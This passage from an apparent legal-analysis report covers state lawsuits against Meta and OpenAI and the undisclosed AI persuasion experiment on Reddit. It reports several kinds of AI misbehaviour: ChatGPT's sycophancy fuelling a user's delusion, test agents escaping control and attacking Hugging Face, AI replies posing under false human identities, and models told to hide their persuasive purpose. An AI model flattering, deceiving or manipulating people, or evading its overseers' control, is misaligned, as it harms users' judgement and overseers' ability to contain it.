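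He found no earlier New Mexico case that had created such a fund. He relied on the lead paint case and a 2025 federal appeals court ruling about opioids in West Virginia. Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that public nuisance law does not extend to the sale of a lawful product. The fund would therefore be more vulnerable on appeal than the civil penalty, which rests on a clear statute. The five-year period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

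Biedscheid also ordered Meta to hide "like" counts from New Mexico users under 18 by default, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and limit their combined use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month. The order bars Meta's AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them. Meta had argued that teenagers constantly get around its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid held that a company should expect such misuse. Developers of other AI agents may also find it hard to blame users for ignoring instructions.

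He refused to restrict endless scrolling, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, although he thought they made the apps very hard for teenagers to put down. One reason was Section 230 and the First Amendment. The other was that he had power over only one company, and limits on Meta alone could damage its business and send teenagers to its rivals. He thought legislatures or regulators should deal with features common to the whole industry.

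### What 29 states had to prove

Thirty-three states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and 29 took the case to trial, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who is also hearing the school districts' cases, refused to decide the states' case in Meta's favour without a trial. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 29 June. Three kinds of claim survived, and none depended on what had happened to a particular child.

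| Claim | What the states had to prove | Meta's main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Meta made false or misleading statements in the course of trade. Some states also require that the statement mattered to consumers or that the speaker knew it was false. | "Social media addiction" is not a recognised diagnosis, so denying it cannot be a lie |
| Unfairness | Appearance filters, weak tools for limiting time, or the option of several Instagram accounts harmed teenagers by encouraging compulsive use | The states had not separated the effect of these features from that of social media in general |
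| Children's privacy | Meta collected personal data from children under 13 without parental consent, and either aimed part of its service at them or actually knew their age | The apps are for a general audience, and Meta only suspected that some users were under 13 |

The states had evidence of more than a hundred allegedly deceptive statements. In 2021, for example, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested its products were addictive. But an employee had written internally that "IG is a drug", and Zuckerberg agreed under questioning that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users.

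A diagnosis helped K.G.M. prove her illness, but the states did not need one because their claims were about what Meta had said. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could reasonably understand Meta's denials to mean that it had not designed its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively. If it had, the denials were misleading, whatever psychiatrists call the problem.

Meta also argued that many of the statements were not part of any trade because they were made in congressional hearings, calls with investors and similar settings. Gonzalez Rogers had already held that people give their personal data in exchange for using the apps, so consumer protection law can apply even though they pay no money. The same reasoning would help a state suing the supplier of a free AI agent that makes its money from users' data.

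The children's privacy claim rested on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 federal law that state attorneys general can enforce. Before trial, the judge ruled that Meta had not complied with the law's requirements on parental notice and consent, because it maintained that they did not apply to it. She left for trial the question of what Meta knew, which under the law includes facts it deliberately avoided learning. Meta's evidence included an employee's report that 70% of the accounts whose owners changed their age to under 13 seemed to be involved in fraud. The states had a 2020 memo warning that holding information about under-13 users put the company's compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". Ramakrishnan fears that liability would also give AI developers an incentive not to know.

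The states also accused Meta of training AI models on data from accounts it had flagged as belonging to children. Meta denied this and argued that the law covers only data collected by a company that already knows the user's age. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that reading. A company that later learns a user is under 13 has to get a parent's consent or stop using the data.

Finally, the states sought disgorgement. Their expert estimated Meta's advertising profits from people who, as teenagers, had used its apps for more than a set time each day, with thresholds from half an hour to five hours. Meta replied that the expert had not shown that these people would have used the apps any less if it had behaved lawfully. This is a serious objection, because unlawful conduct would account only for the profit Meta would not otherwise have made. The judge left the issue for trial.

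### The August 2026 settlement

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). The two sides settled in its second week, after more than two years of negotiations, according to the state attorneys general's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the details and approved the deal the same day, 26 August (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc*, 2026).

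Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. It owes the last $5 billion or so only if two other companies accept similar limits and each agree to pay the states about $5.3 billion, States Newsroom reports. If both did, the states would receive nearly $28 billion from the three companies. A separate agreement with Texas brings Meta's possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

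Meta would owe the extra payment only when teenagers could no longer escape its limits by moving to those two rivals, which may explain why it would accept it. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the arrangement "will only work if all our peers join us". Biedscheid had worried about the same problem but could do nothing about it.

Meta agreed to changes that a jury might not have been able to impose. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. If Meta's rivals join, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, offer a feed that does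 not use personal data, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Gonzalez Rogers had barred the school districts' claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, but a company can still agree to provide them in a settlement. The settlement also requires an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information, who can take concerns to the attorneys general. Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for a monitor because the state's standards for one were too vague. His limit of 90 hours a month allows three hours a day, compared with the settlement's two, but he did not let parents lift it.

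### How much each state receives

States Newsroom reports that the shares depend on population, but the amount per resident varies. Alabama's $117 million comes to about $23 per resident, California's minimum of $1.5 billion to about $38, and New Jersey's $525 million to about $55. One likely reason is that California and New Jersey were among the 29 states that went to trial, and Alabama was not.

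About 18 million people aged 13 to 17 live in the states that settled. The minimum payment is about $670 for each of them, or $67 a year. New Mexico's $942 million is ten times as much, about $6,700 for each of its teenagers. The settling states got their limits and their money without risking a loss at trial or on appeal, a risk New Mexico still faced when its judge ruled. Even so, the gap suggests that Meta paid a low price to settle.

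The payments are also small relative to Meta's revenue. At $1.2 billion a year, the minimum equals a little over two days of revenue. If Meta pays in ten equal annual instalments and money earns 5% interest, the $12.1 billion is worth just over $9 billion today.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to join. He called the payouts "peanuts" and said that Florida would see Meta at trial, according to Orlando Weekly. His case will test whether Florida can do better on its own, as New Mexico did.

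### Where the money goes

None of the money goes directly to teenagers who became ill or to their parents. Most of it will go to the states' consumer protection funds, and some states will direct money to mental health and media literacy programmes (Hughes, 2026, *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts*). California has earmarked its share for preventing or repairing harm to young people from social media, but the Legislature and Governor will decide how to spend much of it. South Dakota receives $53 million. Its attorney general thinks lawmakers should decide how to spend the money and wants them to put some of it towards consumer protection (Hult, 2026, *South Dakota attorney general urges beefed-up consumer protection*).

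Spending on consumer protection could pay for the next investigation, which matters when individuals have no reason to sue. But a state can easily use new money to replace what it would have spent anyway, in which case the people harmed would gain little. New Mexico's abatement fund reduces this risk because the judge divided it into categories and will supervise withdrawals.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, so individuals cannot use the settlement as proof that Meta broke the law. Suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to the privacy group EPIC. The settlement also means no appeals court will rule in this case on whether denying addiction was deceptive, or on how to calculate the profits from teenagers' time.

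### Documents, children and AI agents

Attorneys general could use the same statutes against the shopping agent. Suppose its supplier promised the lowest price while ranking sellers by commission. If the agent's 10 million users were spread evenly across the United States, about 62,000 would live in New Mexico, and they would have lost $372,000 in total. If jurors decided that half of them would have refused the agent had they known about the commissions, the maximum penalty would be $155 million (31,000 × $5,000). That is more than 400 times the loss and far more than deterrence requires, unless the state expects to catch very few such schemes. A judge would probably reduce it.

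Evidence would be harder to obtain in a similar case over an AI agent. According to EPIC, the states' claims against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages. If a firm never tested whether its agent steers users, the states would have only its purchase records.

The cases also depended on the users being children. The privacy law protects only those under 13, and a default time limit that a parent can lift would not suit adults. New Mexico already surveyed its students about sadness, sleep and eating, so Ward had data for estimating what caused these problems. No state regularly measures how many adults believe something false because an AI agent told them. Without such data, an attorney general could still seek penalties for a firm's misleading statements about its agent, but would struggle to prove that the agent had created a public nuisance.

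## The states' lawsuits over ChatGPT

Kentucky was one of the four states whose claims against Meta went to trial first. Seven months before that trial, on 8 January 2026, its attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought a consumer protection case against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. He alleged that the company had presented the app as harmless while its chatbots encouraged self-harm and exposed children to sexual content. In November 2025, the company had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

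States have since sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Florida sued on 1 June, eight states on 14 October, Texas on 23 October and California on 16 November, so courts in eleven states now have a case against the company. Most of these states allege that a chatbot can damage people's judgement, but their legal claims depend mainly on injuries and false promises of safety.

### Florida's allegations

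The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against OpenAI, nine of them also against its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic (to please users by agreeing with and flattering them) because long conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. The state's evidence includes a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. This evidence is weak because users had chosen to share the conversations publicly, and because yes is the right answer to many questions.

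The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who never finished high school, is stronger. Over several weeks ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern encryption, and he bought a subscription to keep working on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

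Florida supports its claim about dependence with a Drexel University study of teenagers' online posts about chatbots, which found all six signs of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. For its claim about lost thinking skills, the state relies mainly on a laboratory study of people writing essays with ChatGPT.

The state also alleges that OpenAI's assurances were false, including its statement to parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida says that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch a day before Google's rival product. It also says that OpenAI promised a safety research team 20% of its computing power but provided 1% to 2%.

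### Which claim covers which harm

Each of the ten claims incorporates all the facts, but the harms they name differ.

| Harm | Florida's examples | Claims that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Suicides, a shooting at Florida State University, advice on mixing drugs | Negligence, gross negligence, product liability, public nuisance |
| Psychological | Addiction among teenagers, emotional distress | The same claims, plus unfair practices for features that encourage compulsive use |
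| Economic | Wrong tax advice, fines on lawyers who cited invented cases | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, for presenting an unreliable product as reliable |
| Epistemic: false beliefs | Conspiracy theories, delusions | Only the same consumer protection claims |
| Epistemic: lost thinking skills | Weaker reasoning and memory | Gross negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance, deceptive and unconscionable practices |

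The remaining claim concerns the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

Sycophancy is central to Florida's account of the facts, but Florida doesn't name it in any of its claims. The closest claims concern compulsive use and a chatbot that pretends to have human feelings. Florida also doesn't treat a false belief as an injury in itself.

In its ordinary negligence claim, Florida alleges emotional harm, violence and death, but not lost money. The state's highest court has limited the economic loss rule to product liability cases since 2013, so the rule would not have stopped Florida from claiming it. Proving a duty of care would still have been hard. Consumer protection law avoids that problem and allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida says tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a jury counted one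 violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

### The other states' cases

The eight suits filed on 14 October share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state sued in its own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without foundation that its products were safe. Most of the examples involve physical harm, or advice and delusions that could lead to it, but others involve bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa adds one about OpenAI's testing of AI agents.

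Texas brought only two claims, one under its deceptive trade practices law and one under its law on children's online safety (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). The state wants $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). Texas describes suicides and shootings, but without a negligence claim it does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

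California's case instead concerns OpenAI's control over AI agents during testing. In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

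The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. It argues that governments, businesses and individuals should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. This harm is diffuse and purely financial. If a firm spent $500 on extra security and sued for negligence, its claim would closely resemble the failed claims of the shops near the gas leak. A nuisance claim lets the state ask for an end to the danger without first proving anyone's financial loss, though it must still show that a right shared by the public is at stake.

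### OpenAI's defences and the progress of the cases

OpenAI did not immediately comment on the Texas suit, but its replies to private lawsuits suggest how it will defend itself. In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, in which a student killed two people and injured six after asking ChatGPT about guns and busy times on campus. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If the second argument succeeds, Florida's two product liability claims would probably fail, but its consumer protection claims would survive because that statute covers services as well as goods.

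The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, have also sued OpenAI. The company replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Judge Biedscheid rejected a similar argument from Meta in New Mexico, reasoning that a company should expect users to ignore its instructions.

Florida's case has gone furthest, as the other ten against OpenAI are only weeks old. The defendants moved it to federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had prepared for the move by stating that it was making no federal claims. It used the federal children's privacy law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. On 28 September the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models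 without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

### Evidence that flattery harms judgement

OpenAI has already withdrawn one version of ChatGPT for flattering its users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. Three days later the company began to reverse the update, saying that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It later explained that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

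Florida calls sycophancy a purposeful feature, but OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update suggests that this episode was a side effect of training on approval. Florida's penalties require only that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness might be enough. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because Raine died two weeks before the update and Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The state therefore has to show that GPT-4o was sycophantic outside the few days when the update was live.

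Controlled experiments give the states' case some support. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more neutral chatbot. Those who got the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

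The psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the other one highly biased.

Unlike those two experiments, a 2026 study by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths measured whether people were wrong. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, with an AI model supplying examples. An ordinary model tended to offer examples that fitted what the person already believed, which left people confident but rarely correct. When the examples were drawn at random from all those that fitted the true rule, people discovered it five times as often.

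These results are better evidence of cause than the surveys in the Meta cases, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots. But most of the studies measured the effect of a single conversation, so they don't show whether a year of flattery leaves lasting damage or whether people learn to discount it.

The research on dependence and thinking skills is weaker than Florida suggests:

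- The state cites a four-week trial in which heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much time to spend, so lonely people may simply have used it more.
- In the essay study, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not accurately quote from what they had just written. That was 15 people out of 18. Forgetting an essay that a machine helped to write is also different from losing the ability to write one.
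- A study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked workers how much effort they thought they put into checking AI output. It did not test their skills.

How much a study helps a state's case depends on the legal claim. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of illnesses and found that those using AI models identified the condition no better than those using their usual methods. Florida cites this as proof that ChatGPT is dangerous. But if people did equally badly without AI, the study does not show that ChatGPT made them worse off on average. It is better evidence that an advertisement presenting ChatGPT as a guide to managing one's health was misleading.

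### Whether a small effect on each user can be unfair

Florida law uses the FTC's test for unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The state's legislature has told courts to give the FTC's interpretations great weight. Under the Orkin pest control case, a small effect on each user does not by itself rule out a claim, provided the effects add up to an injury a court can recognise.

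Financial losses can be added up across users. If ChatGPT had 2 million users in Florida, and flattery persuaded 1% of them to keep a $20 monthly subscription they would otherwise have dropped, those users would together lose $4.8 million a year, well over twice what Orkin collected in an average year. If flattery instead made all 2 million slightly more confident in wrong opinions, the total effect might matter far more, but nobody could express it as a sum of money, and the FTC's policy ordinarily excludes subjective harm.

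OpenAI would also argue that people like agreeable chatbots, and the experiments support that claim. Florida's best answer is that Rathje's participants mistook agreement for neutrality. Users can hardly avoid a bias they don't notice, and the fact that they like it is poor evidence that it benefits them. Florida could win on that point and still lose for lack of a recognised injury.

Florida's courts also use an older test, under which a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or "substantially injurious to consumers". Any one of the last three is enough, so the state might not have to prove an injury. It could establish the public policy by pointing to laws that protect children. This is much harder for adults, because no statute protects them from flattery.

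A false statement by the company is the more promising basis for a case. Florida has to show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, but it does not have to measure how much anyone's judgement suffered. The claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and as capable as "Ph.D. level experts" suit this approach well. Flattery is harder to challenge this way, because companies rarely promise that a chatbot will disagree with its users. OpenAI instructs its models, in its published rules, not to be sycophantic, but a court might read that instruction as an aim rather than a guarantee.

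If the company has said nothing, the state must argue that it concealed a risk, with evidence that the risk is real and that the company had reason to know of it. This gives firms a reason not to test for sycophancy, the same perverse incentive that Ramakrishnan fears from liability in general. A statute requiring developers to run such tests and publish the results would remove that incentive and give attorneys general a statement to check.

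### Federal proposals to override state AI laws

Such a statute might not last if Congress overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a single national standard. The order cannot itself repeal a state's law.

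The White House's proposals to Congress, published in March 2026, would let states keep enforcing general laws that prohibit fraud or protect consumers and children. Most of the claims against OpenAI rely on such laws. But the proposals would also stop states from penalising AI developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. That would probably prevent Florida from seeking penalties over the university shooting but leave its case about misleading advertising unaffected.

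The orders the states want are more open to challenge than the penalties. Texas has asked for a court-appointed evaluator to approve OpenAI's new models (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). If the court agreed, one county court would be regulating products sold worldwide, which supporters of a national standard say they want to avoid. Conflicting orders from several courts would strengthen their argument.

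### Elected attorneys general and hired lawyers

People with small losses depend on their attorney general to sue, and an attorney general may have other priorities. Ken Paxton of Texas was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. Klibanoff reports that Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was funding Paxton's campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexual deepfakes. That does not make the claims against OpenAI wrong, but it may explain why Texas sued OpenAI and not Musk's company. Paxton's term ends in January 2027, and his successor will have to decide whether to continue the lawsuit.

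The attorneys general of Arizona and California are Democrats, while most of the others suing are Republicans, so political rivalry doesn't explain the lawsuits as a whole. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), all Republicans, warned Altman in August that OpenAI's products posed an imminent risk. Eight of those 15 states are now suing.

Private lawyers do much of the work on these lawsuits. Ashley Keller of the firm Keller Postman is one of the lawyers on Florida's complaint and also represents Texas. When Paxton announced his case, his office repeated a passage from Florida's complaint almost word for word, including the assertion that users "have lost critical thinking skills". Sharing lawyers lets a small state afford to sue a very rich company, but it also means that a weak reading of a study can spread from one complaint to the next.

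Private firms often take such cases for a share of the money recovered, which gives them a reason to prefer penalties to changes in a product. Florida limits these fees to $50 million. Before approving a settlement, a judge can check whether it also deals with the conduct the state complained about.

A state can also accept too weak a settlement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let OpenAI complete its conversion to a for-profit structure in 2025 under an agreement with his office. A coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups says the deal failed to protect the company's charitable mission and has asked him to reopen it (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). Members of the public usually cannot force an attorney general to sue.

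### The suit to halt frontier AI development

Some groups have therefore sued for themselves. On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

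Bonta used the same body of law four days later, but he does not have to show a loss. Since 2004 California has allowed private parties to sue for unfair competition only if they have lost money or property because of it. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, though time spent preparing the lawsuit itself does not count. The nonprofits could therefore rely on the hours their employees have spent on AI risks, much as Breathitt County relied on its teachers' time.

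The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that building a model, as opposed to selling or advertising one, is an unfair business practice. The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but less useful for proving deception, because a company that publicly describes a risk is not hiding it. Private claimants cannot get damages under the statute, only court orders and the return of money taken from them, so the case depends on the request for a halt. Biedscheid refused to restrict Meta's algorithms partly because he had power over only one company. The nonprofits have sued five companies, but a California judge would have no power over developers in China, and may well decide that legislators should settle a question of this size.

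## The undisclosed AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write replies to posts on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, to see how often the replies would change people's minds. They did not tell the forum's users that the replies were written by AI, and they often posted them under invented identities. Dozens of people said that a reply had changed their mind. None of them appears to have received any compensation.

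### Sixteen drafts for every reply

Almost 4 million people belong to r/changemyview. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The researchers used deltas as their measure of persuasion.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' write-up, describes three versions of the experiment, which they assigned to posts at random. In the generic version, AI models saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third version, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, an AI judge picked the best, and an account posted it at least ten minutes later. A researcher checked every comment for harmful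 content.

That check let through many false claims. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments whose supposed authors were a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers' profiling instructions, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces, also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

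*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reported that the team tried to launch 34 accounts, but within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments from the other 13. These accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the rest had since been deleted.

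Generic AI comments won a delta 16.8% of the time, personalised ones 18% and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 2.7% for human comments. If the three AI groups were equal in size, about 70 people awarded a delta to an AI-written comment.

The comparison favors the AI, because the human figure includes every careless first reply, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The experiment did not test whether the changes of mind lasted, and its results cannot separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented life stories. Guessing people's traits added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

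### What the moderators, Reddit and the university did

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers disclosed the experiment to its moderators, who told members on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but replied that the risks to users were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

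Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts, and a spokesperson said the company had identified most of them itself (Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and comply with the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews. Reddit does not appear to have sued.

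### Deceit without a loss

Deceit looks like the obvious claim. The claimant must show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement of fact and meant the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant reasonably did so and suffered a loss as a result. The economic loss rule does not apply to deliberate lies.

Most of this would be unusually easy to prove. "I am a Black man" is a statement of fact, and because a researcher had reviewed each comment, the team could not blame the software for the lie. Most claims about changed beliefs fail on causation, but the evidence is stronger here. By awarding a delta, the poster publicly identified the comment that had changed their mind. If only 2.7% of posters would have given a delta to an ordinary human reply, about five in six of the deltas for generic AI comments are attributable to the AI. The weaknesses of that comparison also affect this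 estimate, but a civil court needs only a probability above one half.

The fraud claim fails because someone who changed their mind about teachers' pay after reading a false life story has lost no money. In 1615 an English judge, John Croke, held that "fraud without damage, or damage without fraud, gives no cause of action", and both English and American law still follow this principle.

*Wilkinson v. Downton* (1897) shows what a claimant would need. As a practical joke, a man told Lavinia Wilkinson that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. She suffered a severe shock and weeks of illness. The court awarded her £100 for the illness, under a new rule about deliberately causing physical harm, and 1s 10½d for deceit, to cover the train fares of the people she had sent to fetch her husband. A rape survivor who had confided in the fake survivor on Reddit and became seriously ill on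 learning the truth might have a similar claim. American courts would also require outrageous conduct and severe distress, so most members who were merely angry would fail.

### Negligence, consumer law and data protection

A negligence claim would be weaker still, since it would need the same kind of illness as well as a duty of care.

Consumer protection law generally covers conduct in trade or commerce, and the researchers were not selling anything. If a supplement company had run the same accounts, posing as satisfied customers, the Federal Trade Commission could have sought civil penalties under its 2024 rule against fake reviews and testimonials, even though readers would have been no more deceived than they were by the researchers.

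Data protection law offers more, at least to people whose histories the AI had profiled. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data revealing ethnic origin or political opinions. It can apply to an organisation outside the EU, such as a Swiss university, if that organisation monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. The researchers could reply that the posts were public and that the law makes allowances for research. The first reply is weak where a model inferred a trait that the user never stated.

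The EU's highest court considered a similar complaint in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, and one man, offended by the party it had matched him with, asked for €1,000. The court held that a breach of the GDPR does not justify compensation unless the claimant shows actual damage, which can be non-financial and need not be serious.

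A Reddit user in the EU might therefore recover compensation for distress or loss of control over their data. But only about a third of the 1,061 posts, or roughly 350, would have been in the personalised group. Even if all of those posters lived in the EU, their claims would total about €35,000 at the €100 each that Germany's highest civil court suggested in the Facebook scraping case. The compensation would also be for the profiling, so a person deceived by a comment in the generic group would get nothing under this law.

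### Whose contract the researchers broke

The researchers most clearly broke Reddit's user agreement and its rule against misleading impersonation, but their contract was with Reddit. Courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that person rights under it, and a website's terms rarely do. Reddit's users would therefore have difficulty enforcing the agreement, as would its volunteer moderators.

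Reddit could sue for the cost of finding and removing the accounts. It has a commercial reason to care, because people visit the site to read what other people think. But its interests differ from its readers'. It could reasonably accept an apology and a promise not to repeat the experiment, and the readers would have no say. Section 230 would also stop them from suing Reddit over the comments.

### What larger experiments found

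Far larger experiments have since measured how well AI persuades. In the biggest, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical AI moved their ratings 9.4 points towards its side compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

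Personalisation added less than half a point, which fits the Reddit result. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive.

It also made more mistakes. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions but only 62% when it was told to use information. The researchers estimated that an AI tuned in every way for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

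People do not seem to have been persuaded by the falsehoods. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up facts, its accuracy fell but it was no more persuasive. This makes it harder to sue over a false claim, because plaintiffs would have to show that they relied on it, and the developer could answer that the twenty other claims in the conversation would have convinced them anyway.

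A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by a further 4.6. The AI's advantage was mostly speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had practised against it matched it.

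*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes trials in which models, told to hide their purpose, tried to get people to sign real British petitions. In the same series, AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Signing a petition costs nothing, but a deceit claim could succeed over a donation, because somebody who gives £20 to a person who doesn't exist has lost £20.

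### When the chatbot has to find an opening

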